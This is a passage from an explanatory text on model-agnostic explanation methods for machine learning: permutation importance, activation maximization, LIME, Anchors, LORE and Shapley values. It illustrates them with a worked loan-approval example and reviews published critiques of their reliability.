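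Here yᵢ is the correct answer for case i, xᵢ′ is the case after shuffling, and the loss L measures the error. For a classifier, L can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The first lender's model was right about seven of the eight borrowers in its test set, where only those with a steady income had repaid. Shuffling steady income reduces the number of correct predictions to four on average, so its importance is 3/8. Shuffling debt corrects the model's one error as often as it causes a new one, so debt has an importance of zero. Credit history also has an importance of zero. Yet the refused applicant would have received the loan without the debt. Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy on the test set, which can differ greatly from how much the feature affects the model's decisions.

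Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant.

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on artificial data with ten features, where they knew how much each one contributed. Features 1 to 5 had the same coefficient of 1, and feature 9 had a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. They then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9 as well. For linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

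In a smaller experiment that explains the error, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁, so the data had no cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. When a forest has to predict such a case, some of its trees rely on training cases where both features are high and others on cases where both are low. Changing x₂ therefore changes the prediction, so x₂ seems important although it is irrelevant. Neural networks have a different problem. A hundred networks trained on data of this kind disagreed more and more as the inputs moved away from the training cases.

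Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling a feature and then training a new model, or drawing the feature's new values only from those plausible given the other features. They compared one of these alternatives with ordinary permutation importance on data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under the ordinary method but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest, presumably because the new forest could get much of the same information from other features. This is useful for deciding which data to collect. It is less useful for explaining the original forest, which may well have relied on temperature. (Zhou joined them for the version published in 2021.)

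### What counts as the right importance

The newest evidence supports the warning but also shows that researchers disagree about how to define a feature's true importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ten-feature test and defines true importance by the information that only that feature provides. By this standard, the importance of features 1 and 2 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, which puts them below a feature with half their coefficient. Hooker and Mentch had judged the rankings by the coefficients. Linear models meet Hooker and Mentch's standard but not the one Borgonovo and colleagues use.

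Borgonovo and colleagues' main remedy is to predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. They first convert the values to a normal distribution, so that the shuffled values stay within the observed range. When they applied this to a linear regression with interaction terms on the Boston housing data, the importance of the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72. The original figure was implausible because it measures added squared error, and the house prices had a variance of only 84. A second way of restricting the shuffle left the same feature at 54, so the importance still depends on how the shuffle is restricted. The random forest was much less affected.

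They also built two importance scores from ALE, but these depended on the choice of intervals, and one ranked the features wrongly in the ten-feature test. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that methods that account for correlations and methods that ignore them often give drastically different results, and that both have serious shortcomings.

Restricted shuffling can miss an input that the formula uses. Among the lender's applicants, a company pension and a steady income always go together. Free shuffling gives income an importance of 0.375 and the pension zero, which matches the formula. If the analyst shuffles income only among people with the same pension status, nothing changes, so income also gets zero. An analyst who wants to know what the formula uses should therefore shuffle freely, even though this creates some impossible applicants. An analyst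 who wants to know which data the lender could do without should use restricted shuffling.

### Activation maximization

For a network that classifies photographs, a curve for a single pixel would be of little use. Activation maximization instead chooses one unit of the network and searches for an image that excites it:

x* = the image x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A typical search starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes each one slightly, using the network's gradients to determine which changes increase the activation.

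The lender's formula shows why the penalty matters. Among real applicants, the highest score is 0.9, which goes to someone with a steady income, a long history and no debt. But if the search can use any number, it can reach 36.2 by setting income and history to 10 and debt to −10. Images pose the same problem even though pixel values have a fixed range, because almost all combinations of those values look like noise, and training on photographs does little to control how the network responds to them. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study in which networks assigned labels with 99.99 per cent confidence to images that people could not recognize.

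Researchers therefore restrict the search. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues added penalties that favour more natural images. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues searched through the inputs of a second network that generates images, which made the results look almost real. But some of the detail in a realistic picture comes from the generator, and the picture alone does not show which details activate the unit. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, and a single picture may show only one of them.

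Testing whether a network unit behaves as expected on new inputs gives firmer evidence of what it represents than an image made to excite it. Guidotti and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a single unit of a text network distinguished positive from negative sentiment about as well as strong existing methods.

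## Fitting a simple model or rule around one decision

A global surrogate can disagree with the black box about the applicant who asked for an explanation, whereas a local surrogate only has to match the black box near that case. The best-known method for building a local surrogate is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced in 2016 along with the husky experiment.

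### How LIME works

LIME explains a single output in five steps:

1. *Simplify the input.* LIME describes the case with yes-or-no features that a person can understand, even if the black box uses something else. For a text, these are the presence or absence of each word. For a photograph, they are patches of similar pixels, each either visible or greyed out.
2. *Make variations.* LIME switches off a random selection of these features, and repeats this thousands of times.
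3. *Query the model.* It converts each variation back into the format that the black box accepts and records the output, usually the probability of a class.
4. *Weight by closeness.* Variations that resemble the original case count for more.
5. *Fit a sparse linear model.* The user chooses a maximum number of features, K. LIME selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares. These coefficients are the explanation.

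Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the case to explain, z is a variation and z′ is its yes-or-no description. The loss L is large when g differs from the black box f on variations close to x. The proximity kernel πₓ sets the weight of each variation from its distance D to x, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. The complexity penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise.

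One of the paper's tests used a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, did worse on the test posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent). Online workers without expertise in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier by reading the explanations.

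The paper also reports that LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the features used by simple models with known workings, but it describes two limits. Yes-or-no features cannot express some reasons. For example, no set of visible patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". And if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will describe it well.

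### Two neighbourhoods and two rankings

The refused applicant has a steady income and a debt but no long credit history. With three features there are only eight possible cases, so LIME could query them all. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit to the lender's scores is

g = 0.125 + 0.45S + 0.25H − 0.2D

Now suppose that only the applicant and the three cases that differ from theirs in one feature count. The applicant's score is 0.3. It would be 0.0 without the steady income, 0.7 with a long history and 0.5 without the debt, so the fit is

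g = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4H − 0.2D

Income matters more than credit history in the first explanation and less in the second. The interaction between the two features causes the reversal. The first fit averages the two effects of a steady income (0.3 without a long history and 0.6 with one), while the second uses only the value for people like the applicant. (LIME's software would score the feature "no long history" for this applicant, so the coefficients for history would be −0.25 and −0.4.)

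Each fit is the best linear description of its own neighbourhood. The first is off by 0.075 on all eight scores, including the applicant's own. The second is exact for the four cases it uses but gives 0.4 instead of 0.1 for someone with a long history and a debt but no steady income. The second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what a single change would achieve.

In practice, the kernel width decides between them. According to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the software for tabular data gives a variation with k changed features the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where ν is the width. Applied to all eight cases, this gives:

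| Kernel width ν | Weight of a case with one change | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| close to zero | close to 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) gives the standard width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 1.30 for three features. At that width, LIME would give the applicant nearly the same answer as if all eight cases counted equally.

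The problem also occurs with real data. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data. The explanation changed drastically with the width, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. This is probably because the variations then weigh so little that the software's penalty on large coefficients outweighs them. Gaudel et al. also point out that the software's default width of 0.75 comes with no justification. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows mathematically that an unlucky width can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that is important to the prediction.

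LIME's neighbourhood for tabular data is also less local than the name suggests. By default, the software divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. For each variation, it picks a bin at random for every feature, so on average three quarters of the features leave their original bin. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the case is in. Two applicants in the same bins would therefore get the same coefficients, even if the lender's cut-off lay between their incomes and only one got the loan. A small rise in income that moved an applicant into the next bin could change the explanation completely.

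Garreau and von Luxburg also reported more reassuring results. If the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For decision trees, however, they found artefacts that could mislead a reader.

### Anchors

Readers cannot tell from a list of coefficients which other cases the list applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", so a reader might wrongly expect "not" to have a positive influence in a sentence containing "not good".

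They propose explaining a prediction with an "anchor", an if-then rule that makes the prediction almost certain whatever the values of the other features. Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision of A = share of the variations satisfying A that get the same prediction as x

coverage of A = share of all variations that satisfy A

The search starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds one condition at a time, choosing from those that x satisfies. It estimates each candidate's precision by querying the black box on variations of x that satisfy the rule, and spends most queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. After each round it keeps the ten best candidates. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is, with high statistical confidence, at least 95 per cent.

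For the refused applicant, with all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, the main candidates are:

| Conditions | Kinds covered | Kinds refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 100% |
| steady income | 4 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| debt | 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| no long history | 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| debt and no long history | 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 100% | 12.5% |

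The search returns the rule "debt and no long history". The rule omits income because the lender refuses people with a debt and no long history whether or not their income is steady. If the user had accepted a precision of 75 per cent, "debt" alone would have been enough, because the lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with a debt.

An anchor gives a sufficient reason for the decision but does not show how to change it. This applicant would get the loan after paying off the debt, but someone without a steady income could receive the same anchor and would still be refused after paying off theirs.

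Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME using simulated users, who applied the explanation of one case to others. Across three data sets and three kinds of model, users with anchors predicted the model's output correctly 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Users who applied LIME's coefficients to every case were right 66 to 81 per cent of the time. The comparison favours anchors, because LIME's coefficients are only meant to hold for cases similar to the one explained.

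They also tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students saw one or two explanations and then predicted the model's output for new cases, or answered "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts income, students with an anchor answered for 43 per cent of cases and were always right. Students with a LIME explanation answered for 89 per cent and were right 68 per cent of the time, which is roughly 61 correct answers and 28 errors per 100 cases. Anchors are therefore preferable where a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally precise on this data set, but students with anchors were much more precise on data about former prisoners. Students answered faster with anchors in every comparison.

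Anchors work poorly for cases near the decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. For one person whose probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race, sex, occupation and country, so it covers hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in these cases.

### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues presented LORE, a method for tabular data, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). LORE produces a rule for the decision and rules for reversing it. They objected that LIME's random variations may include too few cases on one side of the decision boundary, so LORE uses a genetic algorithm to search for useful cases.

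The algorithm starts with 500 copies of the case x. In each of ten generations, it selects the fittest copies, swaps features between some of them and changes other features at random. The fitness of a candidate z is

fitness(z) = [1 if b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

where b is the black box and d is a distance between 0 and 1. This rewards cases that are close to x and receive the same decision, but not x itself. A second run rewards close cases that receive the opposite decision. LORE then trains a decision tree on both sets, using the black box's decisions as labels.

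The path that x takes through the tree becomes the factual rule. To find the counterfactual rules, LORE searches every path to the opposite decision and keeps those with the fewest conditions that x fails. Suppose the local tree for the refused applicant is the lender's three-level tree. The factual rule is then that an applicant with a steady income, no long history and some debt is refused. Two paths lead to approval, one through a long history and the other through having no debt, and the applicant fails one condition on each. LORE would therefore present both as ways to get the loan.

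LORE's local tree can give a different answer from the black box on the case it is supposed to explain, and its rule then explains a decision that the black box did not make. In tests on three data sets with three kinds of black box, the tree matched the black box on the case being explained 90 to 100 per cent of the time. LIME matched it 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons.

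The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. LORE can use such a rule to change a specific case so that it should receive the opposite decision. The tree and the black box agreed on only 59 per cent of these changed cases on average, so about four in ten of the suggested changes would not have worked. The other methods the researchers tried for generating neighbours did worse. A lender should therefore run each suggested change through its model before passing it on to an applicant.

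In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues say LORE performs better and gives clearer explanations than LIME and Anchors. The same six researchers designed LORE, and they had not tested whether people understood its rules. In their own example from a German credit data set, LORE and Anchors gave quite different rules for the same applicant. LORE's rule used the loan amount, housing, other debtors and credit history, while the Anchors rule used credit history and the length of the loan.

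### Different answers from one run to the next

All three methods use random variations, so running one twice may give different explanations of the same decision. For example, if LIME happens to sample mostly applicants with a long history, its estimate for steady income moves from 0.45 towards 0.6. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) lists instability as the most common criticism of the method.

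*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures of stability across repeated runs. The first measures whether LIME selects the same features each time, and the second measures whether each feature's coefficients agree. An explanation can score high on one and low on the other. A common alternative is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

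Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and compared the features in the rules. For neural networks and support vector machines, the average similarity was 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors. The same laboratory later extended LORE to grow several trees from separate neighbourhoods and merge them, which makes the rules more stable.

For LIME, Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features across runs for 50 cases per data set. Each method could query a random forest 500 times. The table shows the results for LIME, four of its variants and their own method, EAGLE:

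| Method | Main change from LIME | COMPAS | German credit | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GLIME | samples only close to the case | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| DLIME | takes neighbours from clusters of real cases | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Tilia | fits a small decision tree | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| BayesLIME | queries where predictions are uncertain | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
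| EAGLE | queries where coefficients are uncertain | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Two runs of LIME typically shared about four of their top five features. GLIME and DLIME were less stable than LIME, which they were meant to improve. DLIME's result is surprising because its designers removed the random sampling to make the results repeatable. The test may have varied something they would have kept fixed.

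### Choosing better samples and stating uncertainty

The simplest fix is to choose the kernel width more carefully. A wider kernel makes LIME more stable but less accurate near the case. *OptiLIME* (2020) chooses the width that gives the most stable explanation while still fitting the black box well enough locally. The most stable explanation may not come from the most relevant neighbourhood, so in the loan example this method could favour the wide fit, which ranks income first.

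Other variants of LIME replace the linear model or the random variations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like neural network as the surrogate so that it can follow a curved decision boundary. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from adversarial pairs, which use small changes that alter the black box's prediction. *Green LIME* plans the variations using statistical design of experiments, so it needs fewer queries. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts the problems these variants address into fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Improving one can worsen another. For example, a tree may follow the black box more closely but take longer to read.

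EAGLE both chooses its samples and reports how uncertain it is about each coefficient. It starts with ten random variations and fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution for every coefficient instead of a single value. It then draws 1,000 candidate variations, scores each one, queries the black box on the best ten and updates the fit. The score is

πₓ(z) × zᵀVz

where V is a matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. A candidate scores highly if it is close to x and would reveal a lot about coefficients that are still uncertain. BayesLIME also looks for informative variations, but it ignores how close a candidate is to x. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the overall uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500.

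This efficiency matters most when queries are expensive or limited. On the COMPAS data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds for 500 queries and LIME took 0.11. LIME could make about 36,000 queries in the time EAGLE needs for 500, and a larger sample also reduces the variation between runs. A lender with free access to its own model may do just as well with LIME and many more samples. An outside auditor who pays for each query has more reason to use EAGLE.

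More samples cannot correct a poor choice of variations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features. In general, explanations that rely on invented cases can be misled by the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. (KernelSHAP, which fits a similar regression to estimate Shapley values, also relies on altered cases.)

EAGLE's uncertainty estimates do not cover the choice of neighbourhood either. Its theoretical guarantees assume that the black box is linear around the case, apart from random noise, but the lender's formula is not linear. With enough queries, EAGLE's estimate for income would settle at about 0.45 if the kernel is wide, or about 0.3 if it is narrow, and EAGLE would report almost no uncertainty in either case. An applicant who saw only one of these estimates, with its small margin of error, would not know that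 another kernel width could reverse the ranking.

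## Dividing a prediction among the features with Shapley values

LIME gives the refused applicant's steady income a weight of 0.30 or 0.45 depending on the kernel width, and the method does not determine which width is right. Shapley values need no kernel and are calculated by taking the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, then dividing that difference among the features. The division rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share what a group of players earn together.

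### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives the value of every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order, and that each receives the amount by which the coalition's value changes when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders:

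φᵢ = Σ [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum covers every coalition T that does not contain player i, and |T| is the number of players in T. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T join before i.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the players' values add up to the value of the full coalition, minus that of the empty one if it is not zero.
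- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- *Additivity*: if a game is the sum of two others, a player's value in it is the sum of their values in the two.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). The features are the players, and v(T) is the model's average output when only the features in T are known. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized the idea with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and its software, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that LIME and several other methods also explain an output as a sum of one term per feature, and argued that only Shapley values give such a sum the right properties.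 In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report that the 2017 paper had been cited more than 34,000 times by May 2025.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the formula contains an error that Shapley's own formula does not. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample with three features, one of them switched off, where the output is 2 but the values add up to 1.

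### The refused applicant

The applicant has a steady income, a short credit history and a debt. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the lender's formula gives these values:

| Known features | v(T), the average score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| steady income | 0.600 |
| short history | 0.250 |
| debt | 0.275 |
| steady income, short history | 0.400 |
| steady income, debt | 0.500 |
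| short history, debt | 0.150 |
| all three | 0.300 |

Three features can join in six orders. Each row below shows how much the average score changes when each feature joins:

| Order | Steady income | Short history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, history, debt | +0.225 | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| income, debt, history | +0.225 | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| history, income, debt | +0.150 | −0.125 | −0.100 |
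| history, debt, income | +0.150 | −0.125 | −0.100 |
| debt, income, history | +0.225 | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| debt, history, income | +0.150 | −0.125 | −0.100 |
| Shapley value | +0.1875 | −0.1625 | −0.1000 |

The three values add up to −0.075, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.3 and the average of 0.375. Debt always contributes the same amount because it doesn't interact with the other features. Income contributes more when it is added before the short history, because it could then still combine with a long one. The Shapley values split this interaction equally between the two features.

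*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the Shapley value with other ways of scoring players. The simplest is to remove one feature from the full coalition and record the change. For the applicant, this gives +0.15 for income, −0.20 for history and −0.10 for debt, which add up to −0.15, twice the actual difference. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large ones. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same here because the lender's formula has no interactions of three features, but Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the actual difference.

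### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot process a case with a missing feature, so v(T) has to stand in for one. There are two main ways to calculate it:

- *Marginal*: keep the applicant's values for the features in T, fill in the others from each case in the data in turn, and average the model's outputs.
- *Conditional*: average the outputs only over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in T.

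For a single known feature, the marginal version is the partial dependence at the applicant's value. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as in the calculation above, but differ when features are correlated. Suppose again that everyone with a steady income has a company pension and nobody else does, and that the pension is now a fourth feature, which the lender's formula still doesn't use.

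| Version | Steady income | Company pension | Short history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.1875 | 0 | −0.1625 | −0.10 |
| Conditional | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.175 | −0.10 |

In the conditional version, learning that an applicant has a pension raises the expected score from 0.375 to 0.6, just as learning about the income does. The two features therefore share the credit, although the model uses only one of them. Adding this redundant column also changes the value for credit history. The marginal version gives the pension a value of zero, but like partial dependence, it evaluates the model on unrealistic cases, such as applicants with a steady income and no pension.

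Like free shuffling in permutation importance, the marginal version is better for showing which features the formula uses. The conditional version may be more useful for showing which information about a person is associated with a high score. For example, it may be useful when the formula uses a postcode closely tied to ethnicity, though it cannot show that the formula uses ethnicity itself. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but estimated them as if the features were independent, which amounts to the marginal version. Users who do not check which version their software calculates may misread a non-zero value.

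If a user knows that some features belong together, the Owen value that Naudot and colleagues describe can reduce this problem. It first divides the prediction among groups of features, then divides each group's share among its members. With income and pension as one group, the conditional version gives each +0.094, and the value for credit history returns to −0.1625.

### Estimating the values

With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coalitions and about 2.4 quintillion orders, so an exact calculation is usually too slow. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, note that exact calculation is #P-hard even for Boolean classifiers in two standard logical forms. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Exact algorithms are fast, however, for some restricted kinds of model, including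 decision trees.

The most direct estimate uses a random sample of orders. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a 2009 algorithm of this kind by Castro and colleagues. It draws an order at random, records the change as each feature is added, and averages each feature's changes over many orders. Users set an acceptable error and the probability of exceeding it, which determine how many orders the algorithm needs. For the applicant's income, every order gives either +0.225 or +0.150, and the average approaches +0.1875 as more orders are sampled.

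KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a version of LIME in which the weights follow from the Shapley formula:

1. *Choose coalitions.* KernelSHAP selects sets of features to keep at the values of the case.
2. *Fill in the rest.* It takes the other features from a set of background cases, queries the model and averages the outputs to estimate v(T).
3. *Fit a linear model.* It fits one coefficient per feature by weighted least squares, and requires the coefficients to add up to the difference between the output and the average.

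A coalition of k features has the weight (n − 1) ÷ [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. If KernelSHAP uses all coalitions, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the applicant, the six coalitions of one or two features each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression gives +0.1875, −0.1625 and −0.10. The linear model does not fit perfectly. It predicts 0.5625 for someone known only to have a steady income, but the true average is 0.6.

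The number of queries to the model is the number of coalitions times the number of background cases. With 20 features and 100 background cases, the full calculation would take about 105 million queries. By default, the software samples 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature, which reduces the number to about 209,000 but makes the result an estimate that can vary between runs.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, calculates the values for tree ensembles without sampling coalitions. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. It tracks all coalitions at once as it moves down the tree. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then add up the results for the separate trees. For an ensemble of T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D, and n features,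 the number of steps grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ⁿ. With 500 trees of 32 leaves and depth five, and 20 features, that is about 400,000 steps instead of 17 billion. TreeSHAP is model-specific, since it needs access to the trees. Its values are exact only for its own definition of absence, and a later version that uses background cases can give different values.

### When the deciding feature scores zero

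Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have argued that even exact Shapley values can mislead, so better estimation would not solve the problem. They compare the values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the case being explained guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be left out. Equivalently, it belongs to at least one set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction, and from which nothing can be left out. Sufficient sets resemble anchors, but they must guarantee the prediction in every possible case, not just for 95 per cent of variations.

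Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, use a model with two yes-or-no features that shows the conflict:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. If x₁ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 if only x₁ is known and 1.25 if only x₂ is known. There are two orders, so the Shapley values are

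φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

In the case being explained, x₁ decides the output but gets a Shapley value of zero, while x₂ makes no difference and gets all the credit. This happens because v includes the rows where x₁ is 0. In those rows x₂ changes the output by 2, so it is not a null player. The researchers chose the outputs so that the two contributions of x₁ would cancel out.

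The lender's formula also shows a conflict, though it was not built to show one. As the applicant's anchor showed, a short history and a debt are sufficient for the refusal, so the steady income is irrelevant to it. Yet income has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.1875 against 0.1625 and 0.10. A reader who ranks the features by the size of their values would conclude that income mattered most. The sign of income's value makes this less misleading, because it shows that income raised the score and so cannot be a reason for the refusal.

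### Are the examples artificial?

Real models may not behave this way, since anyone can construct a strange function, and the early examples were small. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues from exact Shapley values that they can give features incorrect importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that the earlier search went through every possible function and so could not extend beyond a few features. It proves that the problem occurs for Boolean functions with any number of variables. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give a decision tree with four features in which changing any one of three would alter the prediction. The fourth is irrelevant but has the largest absolute Shapley value.

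Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples that address two possible objections to these classifiers, namely that they treat class labels as numbers and that real models are smoother. The new models output real numbers, and one is continuous, with an output that cannot change faster than a fixed rate. They also sketch how to make such a model differentiable any chosen number of times. In each of these models, the relevant feature again scores zero and the irrelevant one does not. These proofs show that Shapley values are not guaranteed to identify the relevant features, but they do not show how often the values fail in practice.

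Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, provide some evidence of how often an irrelevant feature gets a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In two decision trees published by other people, this happened in 151 of 768 cases (19.7 per cent) for the tree that diagnoses meningitis and 82 of 486 (16.8 per cent) for the tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five decision diagrams that Huang and Marques-Silva built from public data sets, the share was between 11.5 and 33.3 per cent. For one patient, the absence of a skin rash was irrelevant but scored −0.14, while the relevant features "vomiting" and "zone" (rural, peri-urban or urban) each scored 0.04.

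The objection is much weaker here because the trees were not designed to produce failures. But the 768 and 486 cases cover every possible combination of feature values, each counted equally, and many of these combinations may be rare among real patients. Most of the failures also concern the order of the features. For the meningitis tree, the researchers report only two cases in which a relevant feature scored exactly zero.

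A more serious objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, so a conflict between them need not be an error. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that a score of zero for a decisive feature will mislead people whatever the score measures. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This is true if "influence" includes the feature's effect on other cases, but false if it means the power to change this prediction. The critics are right that users should not read zero as "did not matter here", but they go too far in treating every non-zero value for an irrelevant feature as a mistake. The applicant's income did raise their score, and a loan officer may want to know that.

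### Changing the game

The critics keep Shapley's rule but object to the function v. They propose a different one, in which v(T) is 1 if the features in T are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, trace the idea to a 1954 paper by Shapley and Martin Shubik, who measured a voter's power by the chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one. With the new function, a feature gets credit when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, and its score is zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

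In the two-feature example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the refused applicant, the result depends on whether v uses the score, the decision (1 for approval and 0 for refusal) or sufficiency for the refusal:

| What v measures | Steady income | Short history | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average score | +0.19 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
| share of applicants approved | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.375 |
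| sufficiency for the refusal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Using the decision instead of the score already puts the two relevant features ahead of income. The 2024 paper on trustable scores tested a similar change by giving the SHAP software a model that outputs only whether a case gets the same prediction as the case being explained. Across six small trees with 112 cases, the number of cases with misordered features fell from 43 to zero. But this version still uses averages, so it offers no guarantee, and the applicant's income still gets a non-zero value. The sufficiency game sets that value to zero, but it also loses the information that income raised the score. It cannot distinguish someone who narrowly missed approval from someone far below the threshold.

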